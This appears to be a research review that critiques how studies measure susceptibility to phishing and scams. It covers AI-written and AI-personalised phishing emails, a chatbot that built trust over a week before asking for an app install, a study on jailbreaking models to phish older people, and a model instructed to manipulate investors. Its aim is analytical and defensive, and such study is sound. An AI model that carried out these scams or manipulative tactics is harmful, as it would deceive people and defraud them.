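A 2009 blog post from CAIDA called it self-defeating to argue that researchers must deceive people completely because those people would be upset to learn of the deception. The post also suggested measuring how much consent changes behaviour. People who know they will be observed for the next hour will probably act differently, but they might not if the study runs for a year. Even if participants who have been warned fall for phishing less often, the measured rate may still be high enough to persuade a bank or a government to act.

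Finn and Jakobsson are probably right that many people would be happier not knowing they had been studied. But people cannot complain about a study they have never heard of, so a team that does not debrief them will record no complaints, however they would have felt. They also cannot ask the team to delete their data. Anyone who typed a real password into a strange page has a practical reason to want to know, because they may do it again.

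Some employees in recent studies have been treated as Finn and Jakobsson proposed. Ho and colleagues needed a control group that received no training, and about a fifth of the staff were in it. Those who clicked on a simulated phishing link saw a "404" error page that did not mention phishing, and they may still think the link was broken.

### What click rates depend on

The study at UC San Diego Health, among the most careful of its kind, followed 19,789 active full-time employees through eight monthly simulations between January and October 2023. The medical centre randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of four kinds of training, and varied the order in which they received ten different messages. The researchers counted any click on the link as a failure.

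Among the same staff, failure rates ranged from 1.8% for a message about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about holiday policy. Messages about the dress code (27.7%) and a traffic ticket (18.6%) also caught far more people than the technical alerts that people tend to associate with phishing. Results varied even between similar topics, and a message about enrolling in staff benefits caught only 7.6% of recipients, compared with 30.8% for holiday policy. *Different Seas, Different Phishes* (Braun, Hörnemann and colleagues, 2025), which compared simulations across industries, also found substantial differences between lures and between sectors.

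Training mattered much less. On average, people in the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, and the time since someone's last annual security course made no significant difference. An employer that sent the holiday message in January and the Outlook one in June would see its click rate fall from about 31% to 2%, and could easily attribute the drop to a course that had almost no effect.

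In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, and after eight months 56% had done so at least once. About 26% had failed at least twice, and only one employee failed every time. Many employees who did not click in the first month therefore did so later. Both figures are accurate, but the 56% figure is arguably more relevant to a real scammer, who can keep trying.

### Messages written by AI

Bethany and colleagues ran what was then one of the largest comparisons of human and AI phishing, on 9,129 employees of a large US university. A communications professional and GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, each wrote emails from the same three instructions. The instructions called for a supervisor's request for details about professional development, an invitation to reserve glasses for a solar eclipse, and an offer of remote work. All the emails seemed to come from inside the university,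 as they would if a criminal had taken over a colleague's account.

| Lure | Writer | Recipients | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's request | Human | 1,541 | 21.7% | 10.6% |
| Supervisor's request | GPT-4 | 1,490 | 21.3% | 11.1% |
| Eclipse glasses | Human | 1,591 | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Eclipse glasses | GPT-4 | 1,479 | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| Job offer | Human | 1,520 | 4.5% | 1.2% |
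| Job offer | GPT-4 | 1,508 | 4.8% | 0.9% |

GPT-4 clearly did better with the eclipse email and about as well with the other two. Overall, its messages drew clicks from 12.2% of recipients and the human ones from 10.9%. The researchers mark that difference as statistically significant, but their reported t-value of 1.84 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07 on an ordinary two-sided test, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

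The lure again mattered more than the writer, and it also affected what people did after clicking. About half of those who clicked the supervisor's link entered data, compared with 23% of those who clicked the job offer. A single conversion rate would therefore give a badly wrong estimate of submissions from clicks for at least one of these lures.

Although 9,129 people received the emails, GPT-4 wrote only three, so the evidence that AI matched a professional is weaker than the number of recipients suggests. Ho and colleagues found that two messages on nearly the same subject can differ fourfold in success rate, so three different GPT-4 emails might have done worse than the human's. The researchers also edited the human emails slightly to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, urgency and degree of personalisation. This isolates the effect of the wording, but it removes most of the other choices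 that could give a skilled scammer or a machine the advantage. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

Weinz and colleagues (2025) tested AI-written phishing messages at three organisations of very different sizes. According to Czybik and colleagues, the study had 36,699 participants and found click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies, with AI messages sometimes drawing more clicks than traditional ones. The smallest organisation received only about 60 emails, split among three kinds of message, so one person's click changes the rate for one kind by about five percentage points.

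None of these emails used what an AI system could find out about each recipient. Czybik and colleagues tested this kind of personalization in a study of 7,741 staff in Braunschweig. Their program searched the web for each person's email address, then had one language model write a short profile from the first five results and a second write an email to fit it. This cost about three cents per message. They compared these emails with a generic AI-written message, a generic human-written one, and 100 personal messages that a senior researcher wrote, with seven minutes for each.

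Personalised emails written by a human expert drew clicks from 24.2% of recipients, compared with 10.0% for personalised AI emails, 4.1% for generic human emails and 3.7% for the generic AI email. The 24.2% figure comes from 99 delivered messages by one expert, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 34%, but it is still well above the AI's. The language models were small enough to run on the researchers' own hardware, and stronger commercial systems might close the gap. Staff had also received a warning that phishing exercises were coming, which probably lowered all four rates.

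Czybik and colleagues report that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but much of that increase seems to come from who received which email. Only people with some public information online could get a personalised email, while most of the generic ones went to people with none. Among the roughly 300 people who had public information but were sent the generic AI email, 5.6% to 7.6% clicked, depending on how much information there was, compared with 3.2% of those who had none. Among people with public information, then, personalisation raised the click rate by about half. The numbers are small, so this too is approximate, but a fraud team that planned for a threefold increase could be overestimating the effect of personalisation.

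### Where the measurement breaks

Security software often opens the links in incoming mail to check them, and on the server such a visit can look the same as a person's click. This happened at UC San Diego Health in two of the early months, when a wrong setting let Microsoft's scanner follow the simulated phishing links. Ho and colleagues removed every click that came from a Microsoft network address, but this method works only if the researchers know which addresses the scanners use. Suppose 1,000 people receive a message, 40 of them click, and a scanner opens the links sent to another 20 without being detected. The measured click rate would be 6%, although only 4% of people clicked. Counting submitted forms is less prone to this error, because a scanner seldom fills in a password.

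Other faults lower the measured rate. If a message asks Carol to scan a code with her phone, she may reach the false page and want to sign in, but her password is saved only on her work computer. Messages to abandoned accounts or people on leave add to the denominator but can never produce a click. Czybik and colleagues say they calculate rates from delivered emails, but their 10.0% is 330 clicks out of 3,310 emails sent. Out of the 3,177 delivered, the rate would be 10.4%.

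A more basic problem is that the password belongs to a work account. If a criminal used it, the employer would bear most of the loss, and employees routinely sign in to things when a manager asks. Bethany and colleagues sent a questionnaire to the 463 people who had entered data. Only 34 completed it, but they strongly agreed, averaging 4.77 out of 5, that the internal address had made them trust the message. Some felt pressure to finish the task because it seemed to come from their supervisor, and some had discussed professional development with that supervisor earlier that day.

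Carol has no such reasons to send $8,400 of her own savings to a stranger. She might be much more careful with her money than with her employer's password. Or she might be less careful at home, where no security team sends weekly warnings and no colleague at the next desk has just received the same email. A workplace simulation cannot show which is true. A later section discusses whether clicks predict losses at all.

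These studies also test single messages, while the scams in which AI may matter most are conversations. In the comparison by Bethany and colleagues, GPT-4 was used only before the first email went out, so it could not respond if an employee hesitated. "Daniel" would have noticed the delay, apologised for the inconvenience and offered a reason to hurry. The eight months of lures at UC San Diego Health show the effect of repetition, but the messages were unrelated, so none could build on trust gained by an earlier one.

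### Exercises that no ethics board reviews

Employers can usually run phishing simulations without asking an ethics board because they run them as training. According to a CAIDA post, security consultants said in 2009 that many corporations measured their staff by tricking them without telling them. Researchers often attach academic studies to such programmes, which formally removes the need for ethics review. The ethics board at Bethany and colleagues' university decided that the project did not meet the federal criteria for its oversight. At UC San Diego, the board decided that the work was not human subjects research because the medical centre had already collected and anonymised the data. In Germany, neither institution had an ethics board, and the staff council and data protection officers reviewed the work.

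The usual justification is that the emails would have gone out anyway. This is fairly convincing for the trial by Ho and colleagues, because the medical centre designed it to improve its own training. It is weaker for the study by Bethany and colleagues. The university ran monthly exercises, but it compared GPT-4 with a human writer because the researchers wanted to know how they compared, and the researchers advised on the design. Employees had no more say in that comparison than they would have had in an independent experiment.

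Without review, employees' main protection is often their employer's judgement about taste. In December 2020 the web company GoDaddy sent staff an email that falsely promised a $650 holiday bonus and asked for some personal details. The Copper Courier, an Arizona news site, reported that two days later GoDaddy told about 500 people who had responded that they had failed a phishing test and would have to repeat their security training. GoDaddy replied that it took security extremely seriously and that the test imitated real attacks, but it accepted that some employees had found the test insensitive and said it had apologised.

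Many organisations screen their lures to avoid such cases. At the university in Bethany and colleagues' study, a committee of more than eight people, including staff from legal affairs and human resources, approved the templates. Czybik and colleagues read every AI-written email before it went out and removed four. In the 15-month company study that Lain and colleagues published as *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), each of 14,733 employees received eight simulated phishing emails. The company had planned another containing a fake request from its chief executive, but cancelled it after it confused staff.

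An urgent payment request from the boss is a standard form of business fraud, so leaving it out of simulations matters. Screening tends to remove messages about money, fear and personal trouble, the ones most like the scam that caught Carol. Simulations may therefore understate how often people comply, but results from UC San Diego Health make this uncertain. The two most successful lures there were about holiday policy and the dress code, and few committees would have objected to either.

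## Consented studies that hide the staged scam

A research team that wants to watch Carol talk to "Daniel" for days usually needs her to join a study whose description leaves out the scam. Researchers call the approved plan for such a study a deception protocol. It lets the staged scam run much longer than a phishing simulation. But Carol knows that researchers are observing her, which could make her warier or more trusting than usual.

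### How a deception protocol works

The team starts by writing a true description of the study that leaves out the scam. It should still mention anything else that might put Carol off, such as the hours involved, the recording of her messages and contact from strangers.

In *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, researchers at the University of Florida told volunteers that the study was about how well they "understand themselves and others". The volunteers knew about the video sessions, lab visits and emailed questionnaires, but not that the team would also send them simulated phishing emails. Participants needed a personal email account that they used regularly. Testing people outside work avoids one weakness of workplace simulations, where the password at stake belongs to the employer.

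Carol then signs a consent form. If the study uses authorised deception, the form might include a line such as "We cannot describe every part of this study until it is over." She then knows that the researchers are withholding something, but not what to look for.

The staged scam comes later, preferably after enough ordinary activity that the participant has stopped thinking about the consent form. The team decides beforehand which harmless act will end the scam, such as installing a dummy app or promising to pay.

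During the debriefing, the researchers also offer to delete Carol's data. This gives her some control over a study she did not fully understand when she joined, but it can also distort the result. Suppose 10 of 22 participants comply, and three of the 10 have their records deleted out of embarrassment. The measured rate drops from 45% to 37% (7 of 19), although nobody behaved differently.

### A week of chat with a person and an AI

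Gressel and colleagues used a deception protocol to test whether an AI system could build the trust that romance-baiting scams depend on. They enrolled 32 volunteers from the first author's university and its networks, and 22 finished. Those who finished came from 12 countries, and most had a bachelor's or master's degree.

Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days. One was a member of the research team, and the other was an AI system that wrote its messages with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025. The team told the volunteers that it was studying how people form relationships online, which was true but incomplete, and that they would be talking to two people, which was false.

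Both partners worked from a seven-day plan based on scammers' own manuals. The AI began with small talk about food, hobbies and work. On day 4 it pretended to be ill to win sympathy. On day 5 it said it was helping a friend improve a productivity app, and on day 7 it asked the volunteer to download and review the app. The human partner recommended a puzzle app. Both apps were harmless.

The ethics board approved the plan as minimal risk. It accepted that the study was no riskier than ordinary online messaging, where people often can't be sure who they are talking to. The team screened volunteers for severe distress before they joined, kept the conversations platonic and read the chats twice a day. Software flagged messages that suggested anxiety, harassment or self-harm, and a serious alert would have ended the chats and sent the volunteer to a counsellor.

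No such alert occurred, and Gressel and colleagues attribute the ten withdrawals to lack of time or interest. But the debriefing changed how some participants saw the week. One wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." The team had kept the study to seven days partly to limit this kind of attachment.

#### How certain the gap is

On day 7, 46% of participants complied with the AI's request and 18% with the human's. These percentages most closely match 10 and 4 people out of 22. With so few people, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 27% to 65% for the AI and about 7% to 39% for the human (calculated by Wilson's method, which suits small samples).

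The overlap between the two intervals does not show whether the AI did better, because the same 22 people received both requests. Only those who installed one partner's app and refused the other's provide information about which partner was more persuasive.

If all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI, then six people complied only with the AI and none only with the human. An exact test for paired data (McNemar's test) then gives a p-value of 0.03. If nobody complied with both, ten people complied only with the AI and four only with the human, and the p-value is 0.18. The p-value falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if all four complied with both. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but they don't report how many people complied with both or any test of compliance.

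The trust ratings are firmer evidence. Participants rated each partner on a five-point scale before they learned that one was an AI. The AI averaged 3.78 and the human 3.31, according to Greenberg's WIRED article *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026). Gressel and colleagues report a p-value of 0.007 for this difference. We can reasonably conclude that these participants trusted this AI more than these human partners, but we can be less certain that the extra trust made them more likely to install an app.

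#### The two partners made different requests

Even if the gap in compliance is real, it may come from the apps rather than the partners, because the AI always promoted the productivity app and the human always promoted the puzzle app. The researchers told Greenberg that two identical requests would have made participants suspicious. That justifies using two apps, but not giving each partner the same one every time. Swapping the apps between the partners for half the participants would have cancelled out any difference in the apps' appeal.

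The requests also differed in kind. The AI asked for help with something it had worked on, after two days of preparation, whereas the human recommended a game. Many people who would ignore a friend's game recommendation would still spend five minutes helping that friend with a project.

#### Who played the human

The human partners were recruits from the first author's university who had received six hours of training over two days and chatted as part of their normal work. Gressel and colleagues point out that the recruits lacked the months of practice that real scammers have and the desperation of those who are trafficked. They therefore think that real scammers would probably do better than 18%. Since scam workers already use ChatGPT every day, the more realistic comparison for an autonomous AI would be an experienced scammer with an AI assistant, which this experiment did not test.

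The AI also had more time for each participant. It replied within minutes, and restarted the conversation when it judged that the participant was open to more. Participants sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and one described it as "a very good listener". A human partner with nothing else to do might have earned similar trust, so the result may not show that the AI chose its words better. The distinction hardly matters to a scammer, because attention at low cost is one of the main things that AI offers.

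#### What the volunteers knew

Volunteers were paid only if they spent at least 15 minutes a day with each partner for all seven days and completed the survey. Carol could have stopped answering Daniel, as many real targets do, so the 46% applies only to people who have already talked to the scammer for a week. If, hypothetically, 5% of people who answer a stranger's first message were still chatting a week later, and 46% of those complied, the compliance rate among everyone who answered would be 2.3%.

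Excluding the ten volunteers who withdrew also raises the compliance rates. A volunteer who leaves because the chats are dull or take too long is behaving like a target who escapes a scam. If all ten count as refusals, the rates fall to about 31% for the AI and 13% for the human.

The participants' instructions probably also raised both rates. They said that each partner would make contact first and identify themselves as part of the study team, so the request to install an app came from someone a university had introduced. A participant could reasonably assume that the researchers had checked the app, or that trying it was one of the tasks. Daniel had to win Carol's trust without such an introduction. The introduction can't explain why the AI did better than the human, since both had it, but it makes 46% a poor guide to how people treat a stranger.

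Gressel and colleagues write that ethical constraints "precluded simulating real financial theft", and that installing an app involves lower stakes than investing money. They describe the 46% as a measure of "functional trust rather than predicted financial loss". They also argue that their educated volunteers were probably harder to fool than the people scammers target. That may be true, but it concerns the volunteers' skill at spotting fraud, and the study did not offer anyone a fraudulent investment.

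### How the press reported the experiment

News coverage in the summer of 2026 reported the two percentages but left out much of this context. Greenberg's article, published on 30 July, was the most careful. He called the download "only a loose proxy for a fraudulent investment" and explained why the apps differed. But he wrote that the researchers had described the human partner as an expert in romance scams, which does not fit people with six hours of training.

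Two weeks later, a VICE article, Prada's *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (2026), drew on the WIRED report. It described one of the two partners as "a human scammer" and left out the training, the compulsory chat time and the different apps. The study compared a chatbot with university staff, and neither scammed anybody, but the article's readers would have pictured a chatbot beating a criminal.

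Accounting Today mentioned the six hours of training, but its headline called bots 2.5 times more effective as scammers. That ratio fairly reflects 46 divided by 18, but it is based on only about 14 acts of compliance in total, so the data are compatible with anything from no difference to a ratio of five or more.

None of the three articles gave a margin of error. The experiment also took place in early 2025, and Anthropic told Greenberg that the model was no longer available. A current system might do better at building trust, or its developer's safeguards might stop it sooner.

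### Emails to older volunteers

A deception protocol can also use a single email, which makes larger samples practical. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen sent one to three AI-written phishing emails to each of 108 older volunteers, who had consented to "a behavioral study on emails". The volunteers came from a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state. One of the emails offered free coffee at a charity event.

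Heiding and Lermen report that the emails "successfully compromised" 11% of participants, meaning that the server recorded a visit to the link in the email. In computer security, a compromised account is normally one that an attacker has got into. The link led straight to a page that explained the study. No page asked for a password or a payment, so the researchers could not see how many of the 12 people who clicked would have refused to go further.

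The 11% is also a rate per person. The team sent 268 emails and 12 of them worked, which is about 4.5% per message. Both rates use the same 12 clicks:

| Unit | Clicks | Total | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 12 | 108 | 11.1% | 6% to 18% |
| Message | 12 | 268 | 4.5% | 3% to 8% |

The two rates are consistent because each person received about 2.5 emails on average. If each email had a 4.5% chance of success, about 11% of people would click at least once. The per-person rate is useful to a club secretary estimating how many members a small campaign would catch. The per-message rate is comparable with the results of most workplace simulations, which report clicks on a single email. Comparing the 11% with those results would make the AI's emails look more than twice as effective as they were.

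Heiding and Lermen also break the results down by the model that wrote the email. Eight of Meta's 91 messages succeeded, as did three of Grok's 83 and one of Claude's 22. None of DeepSeek's 40 or GPT's 33 did. (These totals add up to 269, one more than the reported number of emails.) These results don't justify ranking the models. With no clicks out of 33, the true rate for GPT's emails could be as high as 10%, above the 9% observed for Meta's. The emails also used different stories, and workplace simulations show how much the story affects the results.

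AI wrote every email in the study, so there were no human-written emails for comparison. The study shows that some older people click on such emails, but not that AI made them more likely to click.

Heiding and Lermen suspect that their rate is too low, because volunteers who know they are in an email study and receive several odd messages within a few days may be on their guard. The rate could also be too high, since volunteers may open a strange email because it looks like part of the study. Without a comparison group that had not volunteered, nobody can tell which effect was larger.

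The researchers later interviewed some of the people who had clicked. One, a retired physician aged 85, said he had recently nearly lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

### The 2024 spear-phishing study

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers produced a much higher click rate. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested spear phishing, or phishing tailored to a particular person. They recruited 101 people, mostly through university flyers and mailing lists, and offered each a $5 gift card or a donation. Participants stated their affiliation and field of work, which they were told would be used to send them "targeted marketing emails". The team did not mention that it would track their clicks.

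The team randomly divided participants into four groups of about 25. An AI system searched the web for information about the people in two of the groups and wrote each of them a personalized email.

| Email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, slightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written and sent by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

In groups this small, one person's click changes the rate by four percentage points. The true rate for the fully automated emails could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. The results are enough to show that these emails drew more clicks than the spam, but not that AI and human experts were equally good, because the study could easily have missed a difference of 15 points in either direction.

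The spam was also a weak baseline. Mail filters kept blocking the original versions, so the team toned the message down until it got through. The final version referred to a research seminar, while the expert email used a well-known university's name to offer students what sounded like paid work as research assistants, and the AI's example email invited the reader to collaborate on research. Much of the gap may therefore reflect the more attractive offers in the expert and AI emails.

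Everyone in the expert email group received the same text, which suited students in general and was not based on a search for each person. It did as well as the emails that the AI had tailored individually. About 40% of those in the AI groups who explained their reaction said the tailoring had made them trust the message, but it did not visibly raise the click rate.

The cover story probably mattered too. Participants had handed over their details and expected tailored emails in return, so the email they received was roughly what the researchers had promised. Someone outside the study would have no reason to expect one. This may partly explain why the rate is so far above the 10% that Czybik and colleagues found for AI-personalised emails among university staff in Braunschweig, although that study also used weaker models.

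Heiding and colleagues suggest that the true rates could be higher, because only 60 of the 101 participants showed any activity after signing up. They counted people as active if they claimed the gift card within a week or clicked on the phishing link. This makes the argument partly circular, because everyone who fell for the email counts as active, while someone who recognised it as phishing and forgot about the $5 gift card counts as inactive. About 45 people clicked, so counting only the 60 active participants would raise the rate from about 45% to 75%, but most of that increase could come from leaving out people who had resisted.

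The study dates from the Claude 3.5 Sonnet era and is now mainly of historical interest, though others have since used its 54% figure to estimate what phishing earns, as a later section describes. Some researchers have become more reluctant to send such emails. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) cites "substantial ethical concerns" about testing tailored messages on their targets, and asks people to rate the messages instead.

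### Staged calls to older people

Two studies without AI, which relied on much less consent, resembled real fraud more closely than any of these experiments because the people who received the calls had no reason to connect them with research.

Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, worked with 644 people, average age 85.6, from a long-running study of ageing in Chicago. The participants had agreed in writing to yearly clinical examinations, and the researchers had their addresses and telephone numbers from many years of contact. In autumn 2021 the team used these details to stage a scam.

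The team invented a government agency, the "US Retirement Protection Task Force", and sent everyone two letters about unusual activity on a file linked to their Social Security and Medicare benefits. It also sent emails to the 223 people whose addresses it had. A live caller then tried to phone each person twice and asked those who answered to confirm personal details. The setup closely resembles the text from Carol's "bank", with a live caller in place of the chat.

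In all, 203 people answered a call or rang the agency themselves. Of these, 97 were sceptical and gave nothing away. Yu and colleagues classed the other 106, or 16% of the whole sample, as "conversion". This wide category includes people who gave the last four digits of their Social Security number, but also people who merely spoke to the caller without showing suspicion, or who confirmed that they had not changed their account, as an honest person might after a genuine alert.

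The rate therefore depends heavily on the step and on the denominator:

| What counts as compliance | Share of all 644 people | Share of the 203 who spoke to the caller |
|---|---|---|
| Showed no suspicion, or gave information | 16% | 52% |
| Gave personal information | 12% | about 38% |
| Gave part of their Social Security number | almost 5% | about 15% |

A fraud prevention campaign could truthfully quote any number in this table. The bottom row is the most relevant to a scammer who wants to steal an identity.

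The emails did far worse than the calls. Of the 223 people who received one, eight (3.6%) clicked on the link, close to the 4.5% per message in Heiding and Lermen's study. The letters are harder to assess because visitors to the agency's website could be matched to a person only if they typed in a code from the letter or email. The website recorded 246 visits, but only 20 visitors entered a code.

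Yu and colleagues believe their figures are too low because a real scammer would imitate a well-known agency and press harder than their caller did. Both points are plausible. However, people who complied with the staged call were no more likely than the others to have reported being defrauded in the past. About 7% of them had, compared with 13% of the sceptical group and 9% of those who never spoke to the caller, and chance could explain differences of this size. Past victims may have grown more careful, or may not have wanted to admit they had been defrauded. Still, the staged call would be easier to trust as a measure of vulnerability if the people who complied had also lost money more often.

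The ethics board approved the experiment, and the researchers did not ask for new consent because that would have revealed the deception. They planned to make up for this with a debriefing and a talk on fraud. The pandemic disrupted those plans, and the debriefing was still in progress when the paper appeared in September 2023, nearly two years after the calls. Some participants may have kept worrying about their benefits, or about a stranger who had part of their Social Security number. Given their age, a few probably died before they were debriefed. The sample also included 82 people with dementia, for whom both the original consent and the later explanation would have meant less. A board that approves a study because participants will be debriefed should require a plan for doing so.

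The other experiment stopped one step short of payment. In 2014 Scheibe and colleagues published a test of whether warnings protect people who have already fallen for telemarketing fraud. Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* describes how volunteers at an anti-fraud call centre first telephoned past victims and warned them about a particular scam. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant rang them and a control group who had received no warning. The assistant falsely told them that they qualified for a federal grant and that a company would charge $279 to help them apply.

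At this point, a real fraudster would have asked for a bank account number, but the research assistant asked only whether the person would accept a package containing information and an invoice. Agreeing is closer to paying than clicking is, because the person has heard the price. But it isn't a promise to pay, since they could still throw the invoice away.

The team sorted the answers into four categories: clear acceptance, sceptical acceptance, hesitant refusal and clear refusal. Both kinds of warning reduced clear acceptance. A warning about the same scam produced more clear refusals, while a warning about a different scam produced more sceptical acceptances. Recording only "accepted" or "refused" could have hidden much of the effect of the different-scam warning, since many people who received it still said yes.

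According to *Effective forewarning requires central route processing*, the researchers selected the past victims without their consent, with help from the US Postal Inspection Service and a commercial company. Criminals had already deceived these people at least once, and the researchers deceived them again. But past victims also stand to gain most from knowing whether warnings work, and the mock call took no money from them.

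In Scheibe's result, a warning about the same scam still worked after two weeks but not after four, while a warning about a different scam still worked after four. This matters for consent forms too, because a form that mentions fraud is itself a warning, though a weaker one than a conversation with a trained volunteer. If Carol signs such a form on Monday and "Daniel" contacts her on Thursday, the study will probably understate how often unwarned people comply. A team that wanted to tell her more could wait longer before contacting her, but might need to wait well over a month.

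## Studies with small sums, role-play or rated messages

Researchers can avoid staging a scam by asking volunteers to invest a small bonus, say what they would do if a caller asked for their bank details, or flag suspicious emails. The volunteers know they are in a study, though the researchers may hide part of its purpose. Such tasks can be run online with thousands of people, and they give an ethics board much less to worry about than two days of messages from "Daniel". But the volunteers risk a few dollars at most, and often nothing, whereas Carol stood to lose $8,400.

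### Investing a $1 bonus

In the Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on finance, health and public policy, and let participants risk part of their pay. An internal review board chaired by independent academics supervised the work.

The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups of about equal size. Two groups chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from 2025, which had a hidden goal such as steering them towards a particular investment. For one of these groups, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear and false urgency. For the other, they told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone. The third group read a set of cards that favoured one option.

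In the finance task, participants believed they were testing an AI investment platform. They received an imaginary $1,000 (£1,000 in the UK, ₹100,000 in India) to divide between two invented funds. In the US and UK versions, the steadier fund might gain about 8% in a good year and lose about 2% in a bad one, while the riskier fund might gain or lose 25% or more. Participants chose the split they thought would earn the most over five years. They then exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, or read the cards, and divided the money again. They could not change this second choice.

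The researchers then measured two actions. They offered participants a meeting with a professional adviser who would help them apply the strategy to their own finances. They also gave them an extra $1, which participants could keep or stake, in whole or in part, on the strategy they had just locked in. A "Historical Market Replay" would supposedly decide what happened to the stake:

| Result of the replay | Value of a $1 stake | Total bonus, including a guaranteed $1 |
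|---|---|---|
| Gain of more than 5% | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| Between a 5% loss and a 5% gain | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| Loss of more than 5% | $0.50 | $1.50 |

Participants had to pass a short quiz on these rules. There was no replay, as the researchers explained in the debriefing.

The most anyone could expect to lose was 50 cents, and unlike Carol's transfer to Daniel, staking the dollar could bring a gain. It was usually a sensible bet. If gains and losses of more than 5% were equally likely, a staked dollar would be worth more than a dollar on average. Someone who had put everything into the steadier fund risked even less, since that fund was described as doubling the stake in a good year and leaving it unchanged in a bad one.

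The model generated arguments for one of two funds, and the platform, not the model, then offered participants the chance to stake the dollar. For some participants, the model's arguments favored the steadier fund, which many real advisers would also recommend. The outcome is defined only as staking money on the chosen strategy, so it may include people who ignored the model's advice and backed the other fund.

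### What changed after the chats

Akbulut and colleagues report each effect as an odds ratio, which is the odds of an outcome after a chat divided by the odds after reading the cards. A value above 1 means the outcome was more common after a chat. An odds ratio can't be converted into a compliance rate without knowing what share of the card group did the same thing. An odds ratio of 2 could mean a rise from 10% to 18%, or from 50% to 67%.

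The researchers also tested whether the three groups differed on each outcome. The table gives the results with the three countries combined.

| Outcome | Finance | Public policy | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing belief grew stronger | More often after either chat, most often with manipulation instructions | More often after either chat | Less often after the chat without manipulation instructions than after the cards |
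| Belief switched sides | More often after either chat | More often after either chat | Most often with manipulation instructions |
| Agreed to a further step | No significant difference (adviser) | More often after either chat (petition) | No significant difference (adviser) |
| Committed bonus money | More often after either chat (stake) | No significant difference (donation) | No significant difference (supplement trial) |

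The chats changed beliefs in all three topics but increased spending only in finance, where staking the bonus was a good bet anyway. In public policy, people who had talked to the model were more willing to sign a petition, but not significantly more willing to give up part of their bonus for the same cause. A study that measured only beliefs or signatures would have missed this difference.

Differences in payment between countries also did not match differences in belief. Indian participants were more likely to commit money in the health and policy tasks, even though their beliefs grew stronger less often. The value of the bonus may partly explain this, but the paper gives the Indian stake as ₹180 in the main text and ₹60 in the instructions to participants.

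In finance, people staked their bonus about as often after talking to the model told not to deceive them as after talking to the one told to manipulate them, so the increase in staking can't be attributed to manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation may have helped people engage with the technical details more than cards did. A comparison with a human adviser or a neutral chatbot would have helped separate these explanations.

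### Manipulative techniques and success

The researchers also counted how often the model used eight manipulative techniques in the policy chats. At least one appeared in 30.3% of its messages when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they did not. Yet the model changed beliefs and behaviour about equally often under both sets of instructions. Othering and maligning, and making people doubt their surroundings, were associated with more belief change, while appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less.

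The model may have appealed to fear because a participant was already resisting, so the correlation between fear and resistance does not show that Daniel should stop frightening Carol. The researchers also did not correct their correlations for the number of comparisons. The counts are uncertain too, because another AI model labelled the messages. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but only 57% of the time on a set chosen to include difficult ones. The evidence still supports the researchers' broader conclusion that counting manipulative messages is no substitute for measuring what people do.

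Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes low mainly to avoid real harm, but they also wanted to detect harms too small to count as "significant" under the EU's AI Act. They argued that small individual harms could add up to a large one across a society. This is a reasonable basis for studying manipulation in general, but it works less well for fraud, where a few victims can lose their savings while most targets lose nothing. Researchers may not be able to identify those few from a study in which participants risk only 50 cents.

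### Why a donation is not a fraud loss

Donations are another way to put real money into an experiment. In the public policy task, American participants could donate some or all of a $3 bonus, in steps of 10%, to a campaign group that shared their final opinion. The groups were invented, and Akbulut and colleagues barred participants from leaving the browser window so that they could not look the groups up. A real target can search for a company's name or phone a relative, so this rule removes one of the ordinary ways people escape a scam.

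Hackenburg and colleagues reported a much stronger effect on donations in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint. AI was almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate real money. Real donations are better evidence about payment than ratings or promises, and professional canvassers are a more demanding comparison than cards.

But people who donate to charity know they won't get their money back, and they choose an amount they can spare. Carol sends $8,400 because she thinks she is keeping it safe, and an investment victim expects to get back more than she put in. To get a donation, a persuader has to make someone care about a cause, whereas a fraudster has to make someone believe a false account of where the money is going, often while a bank is warning them not to send it. An AI system could be very good at one of these tasks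 and only average at the other. The donation result shows that AI can get people to hand over money, but the threefold advantage should not be applied to scams.

### Imagining a scam call

Other researchers put no money at stake and ask people what they would do. In the largest recent example, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 American adults recordings or transcripts of scam calls made with six AI voice systems or by human callers. The calls covered five kinds of scam, including one in which a relative seems to be in trouble.

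Across all five, 16.5% of participants would or might have complied, and the figure rose to as much as 36% for the relative in trouble. Help Net Security's *The script, not the voice, is what makes AI voice phishing work* (2026) points out that these percentages combine "yes" with "maybe". In the scenario with a cloned voice, only 6.5% said yes. A "maybe" is still useful to a scammer, who can keep talking, but how useful is hard to estimate. Suppose 6 people in 100 say yes and another 30 say maybe. If everyone who said yes would pay, the true rate of payment could be anywhere from 6% to 36%, depending on what the other 30 would do.

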